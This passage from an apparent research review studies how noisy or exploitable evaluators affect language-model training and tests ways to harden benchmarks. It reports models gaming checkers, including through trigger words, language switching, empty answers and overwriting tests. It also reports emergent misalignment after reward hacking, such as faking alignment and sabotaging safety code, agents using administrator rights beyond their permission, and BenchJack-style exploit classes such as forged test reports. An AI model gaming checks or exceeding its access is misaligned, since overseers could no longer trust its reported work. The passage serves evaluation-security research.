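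With whole-group errors, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40% and above. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time the model attempted a problem, so no particular wrong program passed reliably. They state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

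Losses in other studies ranged from small to very large. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random, different models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, penalised the model for drifting from its original version, and left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points, so the flips may not have caused all of the loss.

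The type of error matters as well as the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues trained a coding model on rewards with a gap of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

These results mostly support the prediction about the direction of learning. But slower learning still matters when a team has a fixed budget, because the run ends at a lower accuracy. A penalty for drifting from the original model can also make the model settle at a lower accuracy however long it trains, because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not the opposing effect of the penalty.

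A team that knows the error rates can compensate for part of this. If a is the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − a)/(1 − a − b).

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. In training on mathematics problems with these error rates, the corrected runs performed almost as well as runs with clean rewards, while the uncorrected runs did worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If that is right, the uncorrected models were learning the same thing more slowly, and training ended before they could catch up.

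### Checkers that keep rejecting the same correct answers

Errors in real checkers are usually systematic. A program that compares a model's final answer with a stored one may reject 0.5 every time because it expects 1/2. *TinyV* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, addresses these false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 226,000 rejected answers found 38.5% to be correct. Most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recheck each answer the checker rejected. The trained model's final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5, and each training step took about 6% longer.

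Training also converged faster, so the false fails had slowed learning and lowered the result. Xu and colleagues did not report how often their small model accepts wrong answers, so the re-check may have added some false passes, although too few to cancel the gain.

Egashira and colleagues tested a far more extreme fault on long decimal sums. Their checker rejected every answer in English, which at the start was nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. Once the models had found these ways around the checker, their arithmetic improved, so the fault greatly delayed their learning to add and subtract but did not prevent it. The trusted check covered only the number, so it counted the Chinese answers as successes even though they would have been of little use to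 an English-speaking user.

A false fail permanently prevents learning if the model has no way around it. When a checker rejects every answer in some area of mathematics, the model gets no information about that area, and its ability there does not change.

Cai and colleagues found that training on a faulty reward can leave a model worse than it began, which doesn't fit the idea that false fails merely delay learning. Their reward accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the problem and the format of the answer. Identical answers to the same problem always got the same verdict. Correct answers passed more often than incorrect ones in every format, yet training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training on the corrected rewards raised the score to 31.2%, so the faulty reward must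 still have contained enough information to learn from.

### Errors that the model can trigger

False passes can do much more damage if the model can trigger them. Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

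The two words did such different damage because training reinforced not only each word but also the whole approach that came with it. To trigger the first fault, the model opened with "Certainly!" and worked through the sum much as before. To trigger the second, it wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

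C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t.

An output's true advantage is its correct reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right. The standard deviation is then 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If answers with a certain phrase are right 30% of the time, C is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are right 5% of the time, C is about −0.38.

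They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a positive C usually led to a plateau, and common phrases with a negative C led to collapse. Rare phrases with a positive C could still spread, because the model picked them up along with correct work. Rare phrases with a negative C became rarer and did no harm. An error that starts out rare can therefore disappear before selection has much effect on it, unlike the bug-fitting errors in the earlier selection example.

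Another version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it accepted nearly every answer the model gave. Because nearly every answer then earned the same reward, the model had almost nothing to learn from, and about nine tenths of the computation was largely wasted. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low. An audit based only on the initial error rate would have ranked the two checkers in the wrong order.

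These faults were artificial, but models have found similar ones in unaltered language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with a stock opening. Yulai Zhao and colleagues trained a model against this judge and found that 94% of the model's outputs then consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of Li and colleagues' ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model submitted empty answers. The models were doing this consistently within about 170 steps.

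Training with a judge can also make a model worse without such an obvious trick. When Cai and colleagues used a small language model as the only source of reward, the average score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. When they used a rule-based checker instead, it rose to 15.9%. The checker rejects many correct answers, but a model can't earn a reward from it with a persuasive opening.

Models don't exploit every fault, even when doing so is rewarded. In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave judges eight biases. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases less related to the task. A short trial could therefore miss a fault that models would exploit in a longer training run.

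### Training on the leaky tests of a real benchmark

The coding audits found many tests that accept wrong programs but did not measure how training on such tests affects a model. Rajan called for a direct comparison between repaired and unrepaired tests. Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that researchers often use to train models.

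Each MBPP problem comes with about three tests, and a later project added about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in ten separate runs of 400 steps, all on the same 250 problems. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, and the other five used the additional tests. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, so he could not choose a more flattering one after seeing the results.

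The original tests gave rewards 8.37 percentage points more often, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 other problems, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Under the registered criterion, a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable.

That criterion was generous, because a loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of what the models gained from training. They had improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the rest, or about two points overall. Even a loss of about 0.75 points, the upper end of the measured range, would be roughly a third of that gain. The experiment rules out serious damage to the models, but it can't show that leaky tests are harmless in a run that improves a model much more.

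A program counted as a false pass if it passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes that had earned a reward and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others were acceptable programs that failed because the additional tests had faults, such as inputs the problem did not allow. Without Zhang's check, the study would have overstated the number of wrong programs that earned rewards.

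The false passes were concentrated in a few problems, and Zhang could predict which. Before training, he generated 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. On the problems this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of false passes among rewarded programs stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the problem that kept producing false passes the longest, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in the share of false passes. For one of the two, however, the statistical test would have missed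 a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

One reason is that a correct program should always pass MBPP's original tests, which was not true of correct work in the earlier selection calculation. A correct program therefore earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes, so training favours neither. A wrong program that passes on one problem also does not help with the next, whereas "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum.

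Some of the computation was still misdirected. In 11.9% of the groups with any passing program, every pass was false, so the positive part of those updates reinforced only programs that the stricter tests rejected.

### Why random rewards can raise scores

If a coin toss decides every reward, correct and incorrect answers earn rewards equally often, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. However, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. The Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when rewarded only for the right format, and even when rewarded for wrong answers.

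Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Together, these results suggest that the improvement came from something specific to Qwen and the older benchmarks.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can change each token's probability. Suppose the limit is a factor of 1.2. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, since probabilities stop at 100%. Clipping therefore cuts off more of the increases for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, so random updates no longer cancel out and the model drifts towards what it already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for mathematics, so the drift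 raises its score.

A competing explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards shifts the model from working out answers to retrieving memorised ones.

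Neither explanation accounts for everything. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It also notes that the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models depends heavily on prompt wording, such as whether the prompt asks for the answer in a box. Some of the reported gain could therefore come from a model settling on a better format after starting with a poorly suited prompt.

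*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt affects the results of training even when it contains no real problem. Its experiments trained the model OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether each string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when they trained on identical outputs with identical rewards.

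The cause is still disputed and may differ between models. According to most of the proposed explanations, the model learns nothing about mathematics from the reward, and training brings out a habit or memory it already had. A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator works. It is better evidence if a copy of the model trained on random rewards does not improve.

This also affects the studies of noise. Cai and colleagues ran several experiments on Qwen2.5-Math and measured the results partly on MATH-500, where the model's memory may have helped. Their results with Llama are less exposed to this problem. So is Zhang's comparison, because both sets of models started from the same point and differed only in their rewards.

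### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In the experiments so far, the harm has been a model that is worse at its task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on tests also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

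The model learned to cheat on tests, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

After the wording changed, the model still cheated and was still rewarded for it, so the misconduct must have depended on what other behaviour the model associated with cheating. A model rewarded for something its instructions treat as forbidden may become more likely to do other forbidden things, which would not happen if the instructions permitted the behaviour.

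The type of false pass therefore matters. Zhang's models earned rewards for honest but incorrect programs, and he notes that these lack the cheating that Anthropic's result depends on. Weak tests that reward such programs may be much less likely to cause wider misconduct, though his experiment did not measure this. The rewarded workarounds in OpenAI's training runs were closer to Anthropic's case, because at least one involved administrator rights the agent was not supposed to have.

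The researchers in the Anthropic study told the model how to cheat, so the study shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training would get that far. Khalifa and colleagues provide some evidence on how often it would. According to Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa's team trained eight models in an environment where a program could overwrite its own tests, and only two learned to exploit this without help.

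They then prepared six models with example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B was among those that cheated little or not at all. A small amount of contaminated data can be enough to make some models cheat, which matters because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. The experiment measured only cheating on the task, not wider misconduct, so it does not replicate Anthropic's main finding.

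Removing the faulty reward later may not undo what the model has learned. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training on a correct reward reduced the cheating rate to 3%, but the model kept the ability to cheat. Someone who measured only the cheating rate could have concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

### How far the results carry over to large training runs

Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run, or from one model paired with one judge. Llama and Qwen responded differently to random flips, random rewards and examples of cheating, so a finding from one model family may not hold in another.

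The runs were also short. Zhang's longest lasted 800 steps, and each of Plesner and colleagues' runs took about 64 hours on a single graphics processor. Longer training gives a model more chances to find a fault and more time to learn to exploit it. But a model that becomes good at the task gains less from exploiting the fault, which is one reason the share of false passes stayed flat or fell in Zhang's experiments.

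It is hard to say which effect would be stronger in the largest models. They can solve more tasks as intended, but they can also read a test file and work out what it fails to check, which the models in these experiments mostly could not do. The car that stopped on the ramp is a reason not to assume that a trend in small agents will continue in large ones.

The tasks differ too. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which an agent works on a long task with tools, where it could search for the scoring code or change the environment. OpenAI's agents were working in that setting when they attacked Hugging Face. The developers of the largest models have the data to study such tasks, but they publish little about their training runs.

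## Which repairs to evaluators have been tested

A repaired evaluator may still accept wrong work (a false pass), and it may start to reject correct work (a false fail). A fair test of a repair has to measure both, along with the cost. Researchers have measured false passes for nearly every repair discussed here and false fails for some of them, but hardly anyone has measured misdirected effort.

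### Checks before use

The simplest precaution is to run the evaluator on work of known quality. It should pass correct solutions and fail both wrong solutions and an agent that does nothing.

The number of correct solutions matters a great deal. If an evaluator rejects a share b of correct work, n independent correct solutions all pass with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on b is the value that makes this probability 5%, which gives

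b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an evaluator passes all 20 known-good solutions it is tested on, it could still wrongly fail up to about 14% of correct solutions, at 95% confidence. That upper bound falls to about 3% with 100 solutions and to 1% with about 300. With one solution the bound is 95%, so a single pass shows little more than that the task is possible.

The task author's own reference solution is even weaker evidence, because it isn't independent of the tests. An author whose sorting function returns a new list may not notice that the test rejects functions that sort the original list in place. Twenty solutions that all take the author's approach wouldn't reveal the problem either.

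In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) accidentally produced an evaluator that rejected honest work. They let AI agents tighten the evaluator for KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, and kept each change as long as the reference solution still passed. Before the changes, the evaluator accepted 98% of honest submissions by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. The final version rejected every honest submission from both models because it blocked the standard way of submitting custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate but the reference solution doesn't use.

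Testing an evaluator with bad work takes less effort. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises benchmark designers to run an agent that gives empty responses on every task and to treat any score above zero as a flaw. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used both good and bad work to check 20 tasks in which an agent repairs a live software service. A known repair had to pass, doing nothing had to fail, and other agents tried to game each task. The paper compares 12 other benchmarks for similar work and credits none with checking both good and bad work, though a benchmark may lack credit only because its paper doesn't mention the check.

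Testing an evaluator with an agent that does nothing exposes only the crudest false passes. Plausible wrong solutions are a harder test, but they still do not give a bound like the one for correct work, because the formula assumes that the solutions in the check resemble those the evaluator will grade later. That assumption fails when an agent searches for a weakness, because the agent will submit a kind of wrong answer that the check did not include.

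Tasks that are impossible on purpose need checking too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the altered SWE-bench tasks of ImpossibleBench, but excluded 54 of the 348 altered to contain one wrong value and 66 of the 348 altered to contain contradictory tests, because their test files were broken. Some did not compile, for example. ImpossibleBench had checked that the original fix failed the altered tests, but this could not reveal broken files, because any code fails tests that cannot run. Catching them would also have required checking that correct code failed for the intended reason.

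Tasks that no system solves are worth checking because they may be broken or merely hard. Running the reference solution settles some cases. In a set of 202 tasks from two popular benchmarks, two reference solutions failed their own tests. A quicker method is to drop every task a model can't solve. Zhong and colleagues did this before hardening Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and kept 77 of 100 tasks. That suited their experiment, but dropping every unsolved task can also remove sound ones, as with ExploitGym's unsolved tasks.

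### Attacking an evaluator to find its flaws

BenchJack, Wang and colleagues' system, uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where the tested model's work enters that process. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit that should get the highest possible score without solving any task, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit can use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. Anyone can rerun the exploit and see the score, which makes the audit more convincing than a list of suspected flaws.

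The ten benchmarks cover programming, machine learning, command-line work, web browsing, desktop use and network management. BenchJack found 219 flaws in them and got near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on only one group of tasks. Some classes of flaw led to the main exploit more often than others.

| Class of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
|---|---|
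| Agent and evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Agent can reach the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Evaluator runs the agent's text as code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Judging model may treat the answer as instructions | none |
| Text matching is too loose | WebArena |
| Scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench |
| Evaluator accepts reports the agent could forge | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
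| Agent has permissions it does not need | none |

A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the patched versions. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues repeated the process on the four benchmarks that had improved most, and after three rounds the share was below 10% on each and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

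Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in how well patching worked to benchmark design. They argue that a benchmark that runs the agent and the evaluator in the same environment needs a redesign rather than a patch. This is plausible but incomplete, since a shared environment was a major flaw in SWE-bench Pro and patching still worked well there. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. The main results don't include how many correct solutions the patched benchmarks accept, so some patches may have worked by rejecting nearly every solution.

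### Loops of attack and repair

Zhong and colleagues deal with that risk by adding a third agent. In their loop, a "hacker" tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. A change stays only if the solver passes. The hacker is allowed to read the evaluator's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. Fixes for shared code go into a common store, so a fix for one task can protect others.

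Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired evaluators without seeing their code. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and from 62% to 0% when the researchers gave it hints about exploits that other teams had published. These figures apply after a further repair removed the two changes that had caused the evaluators to reject honest work, which brought the pass rate for honest attempts back up to 98%.

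The loop worked less well on Terminal-Bench, which has more varied tasks, even though an AI solver checked every change. The success rate of unaided attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and that of attacks with hints fell from about 50% to 39%. Honest attempts also passed less often, down from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which asks for a repair to a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. The comparison stopped agents from faking a successful result but also rejected valid solutions that changed the calculation.

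The gap in pass rates between honest attempts and attacks shows what the repair achieved. The gap widened from 37 to 49 points for unaided attacks but stayed at about 26 points for attacks with hints, because the pass rates for honest attempts and hinted attacks fell by about the same amount. The researchers count the newly rejected honest attempts as false fails, but honest attempts can be wrong, so some of these rejections may be correct.

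A later version of the loop did better on both counts. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved the evaluator into a separate environment and copied only the agent's output files there. They also tested each repair more thoroughly. A model reviewed it, known legitimate solutions had to pass again, and a fresh solver had to succeed without help. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the evaluators for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, as percentages of all attempts.

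| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Unaided attacks | Attacks with hints | Attacks with the evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| In a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Final version if nobody tests the repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

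The last row is the clearest evidence that stricter tests can increase false fails. Without checks on the repairs, the evaluator stopped slightly more attacks but passed a fifth fewer honest submissions, so a team that measured only attacks would have preferred that version.

Replaying old solutions isn't enough to check a repair. One repaired evaluator accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but didn't copy a file that a new, equally legitimate solution needed. The fresh solver exposed the mistake, and the fixer corrected it. By the earlier formula, 11 passes are compatible with a false-fail rate of up to 24%.

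Repeating the attack after each repair also helped. With access to the code, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks after the full loop, compared with 83.3% when the researchers first collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair under the same checks.

Both teams selected tasks that a weaker model could already solve, so their results provide little evidence about repairs to the hardest ones. In the later study, GPT-5.6 Sol judged which attacks had succeeded and was also one of the attackers. Neither team trained a model on a repaired evaluator, so nobody knows how much the repairs would improve training. Zhang's comparison of leaky and fuller tests suggests that the benefit may be small when a model isn't exploiting the flaws.

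Some flaws also cannot be fixed by changing the evaluator's code. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test can distinguish the two without different infrastructure.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation measures, each used alone. Running the evaluator in a separate environment removed most of the weaknesses in four of the seven categories the paper defines. None of the six measures helped with evaluators that treat an error as a pass, or with criteria that do not capture the intended task.

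In two reported examples, isolated evaluators gave full marks to bad work. In a theorem-proving task, the agent's submission contained a setting that switched off part of the proof checker, so the check that the evaluator ran no longer verified anything. In a task about matching customer records, the agent found the hidden answers online and submitted them in the right format, so they matched the correct answers that the evaluator compared them with.

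As the first example suggests, an evaluator usually has to run a program to test it, and a running program can interfere with whatever is around it. SplitBench, the system presented in *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), therefore separates running the tests from judging the results. It copies the agent's files into a fresh environment and runs the program there on the test inputs. It then sends the outputs to a trusted component elsewhere, which holds the expected answers and decides whether the work passes. Each test, or group of related tests, gets its own fresh environment.

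For a sorting function, the test environment would receive the list 2, 1, 2 and return whatever the function produced. A program that took over this environment could return any list, but a message claiming that all tests had passed would not count as a pass. To pass, the program would have to return 1, 2, 2 without access to that answer.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design. The median cost was about $10 per task and the total about $3,000, excluding coordination and later revisions. Most Terminal-Bench tasks that could not be converted required a running service, special system privileges or a certain speed. A second agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them. The new versions of 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks still accept reported results for tests of existing features, because converting thousands of such tests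 would have cost too much.

The conversion seems to have added few false fails. The researchers graded 1,374 submissions with both the original evaluators and SplitBench, and the two agreed on 98.7% of them. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original evaluator was wrong because it had counted crashed tests as passes. The comparison omits seven submissions that SplitBench rejected because two conversions could not handle a certain type of file. Counting these as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%. The comparison also cannot detect false fails that SplitBench shares with the original evaluators.

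To measure false passes, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attack every converted task twice. In one attempt it knew the general design, and in the other it could also read the grading code but not the answers. The model's safety restrictions stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 243 of the remaining 307. The other 64 passed, but none did so because of a flaw in SplitBench itself.

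Most of them (47) passed because the original tests were too weak. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. Another 12 relied on answers that were already public, three faked the required feature, and two exploited mistakes in the conversion. One of those mistakes was a comment in the grading code that revealed the answer.

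The researchers also attacked the original evaluators. Safety restrictions stopped most of these attempts, but 71 wrong submissions passed. SplitBench rejected 55 of these (77%), which is direct evidence that isolation reduces false passes. The other 16 also passed SplitBench because the tests were weak or the answers were public.

At least 34 of the 180 converted tasks still accept work that doesn't solve them, and repairing the code can't fix this. For example, a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order would accept an empty list, however well SplitBench protected the test. Isolation addresses errors in how a specification is implemented, but someone still has to correct the written specification.

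### A way to report a broken task

The repairs so far change what earns a pass, which doesn't help an agent that has a broken task and no legitimate way to finish it. ImpossibleBench found that some models cheat far less when they can flag such a task and stop. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) studied a similar option on nine EvilGenie problems with faulty checkers. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition.

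Without any intervention, models hard-coded answers or edited test files in 23.6% of runs. Adding one sentence to the prompt lowered the rate to 16.9%, and providing a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority lowered it to 15.0%. A written policy that banned both kinds of cheating lowered it to 9.7%. The tool and the policy together lowered it to 5.3%. This combination worked best for every model and eliminated cheating in six of the eight.

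The two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cheating. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often than before when it had only the tool or only the policy. Gomez had left out six models that rarely cheated, so the average reduction applies to models already known to cheat.

Reports also helped reviewers learn of faults. They were right about the fault 99.4% of the time, and the share of runs in which someone reviewing the output would learn of it was 10.1 percentage points higher than with monitoring of the agent's reasoning alone. For a team with thousands of tasks, this could be as valuable as the reduction in cheating.

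One objection is that agents given an easy way to stop will give up on tasks that are hard but possible. Gomez found no sign of this on the faulty problems. Agents solved 50.6% of them without the interventions and 52.5% with both, according to a separate check that ignored the faulty evaluators, although the 95% confidence interval allows for a loss of 5.4 points. But she did not offer the reporting tool on the sound problems, so her results do not show how often agents would wrongly report a sound task. ImpossibleBench offered its exit option on unaltered tasks and found a fairly small loss of performance, which gives the objection some support.

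The reporting channel saved no measurable effort either. Costs and message counts were about the same with both interventions as with neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in over half its runs with the combined intervention, and those runs were longer than its others, so it evidently did not just report the fault and stop. The tasks were also short, and a reporting channel might save much more effort on work that can last for days, such as the ExploitGym tasks, but nobody has tested this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 20,111 agent sessions on tasks with a wrong test, but every agent could stop and explain why, so its experiments can't isolate the effect of that option.

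None of these studies rewarded a report. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed doing so in training, with graders that give credit for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. Rewards make the objection about giving up more serious, as a simple calculation shows. Let m be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that a task is broken, and s its chance of solving the task if it isn't. Suppose a solution and a correct report each earn one point, a wrong report earns nothing, and a report ends the run. An honest agent then earns (1 − m)s on average by continuing and m by reporting. Reporting pays more when

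m/(1 − m) > s.

For a hard task with s = 10%, this happens when m exceeds 9%, so the agent would abandon a task it considers 90% likely to be sound. If the agent loses one point for a wrong report, the threshold rises to 52%.

Applying the penalty requires knowing which tasks are sound, and developers often don't know. They could train on tasks that they have broken on purpose, provided that they validate these tasks better than ImpossibleBench validated its own. They could also let agents report a fault and keep working, so that agents lose nothing by reporting. In either case, cheating must not earn a higher reward than reporting. Otherwise, an agent that can pass a broken task by editing the test would still have a reason to do so.

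### Telling the agent what the evaluator checks

The best argument for telling agents accurately how their work will be scored is that the ExploitGym agents spent days preparing for a judge that did not exist. Secrecy can also cause correct work to fail, as with the two spaces that a hidden SWE-bench Pro test required.

However, an accurate description of a weak check also shows an agent what the check will miss. When instructed to attack Zeng and colleagues' repaired evaluators, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks with access to the code and 12.1% without it. These figures do not show how often an agent with ordinary instructions would misuse the same information.

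The risk was smaller with SplitBench. Attacks passed in 16% of completed attempts when the agent knew only the general design and in 25% when it could read the grading code. The figures are not strictly comparable, because safety restrictions stopped 41 attempts in the first group and only 12 in the second. SplitBench keeps the expected answers secret, along with a random seed that determines some test inputs, so an agent that reads the code learns how answers are graded but not what they are. An author can make the same distinction in a plain description, for example by telling an agent that its sorting function must return the same numbers in ascending order on lists it has not seen. That requirement gives the agent no information that would help it cheat.

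The claim that disclosure saves effort has not been tested directly. None of these studies gave some agents a true description of the evaluator and others a false one, then compared how much time they spent on checks that did not exist. The risk of disclosure depends on how secure the evaluator is. OpenAI would have needed to secure the ExploitGym flag before telling agents that only the flag counted.
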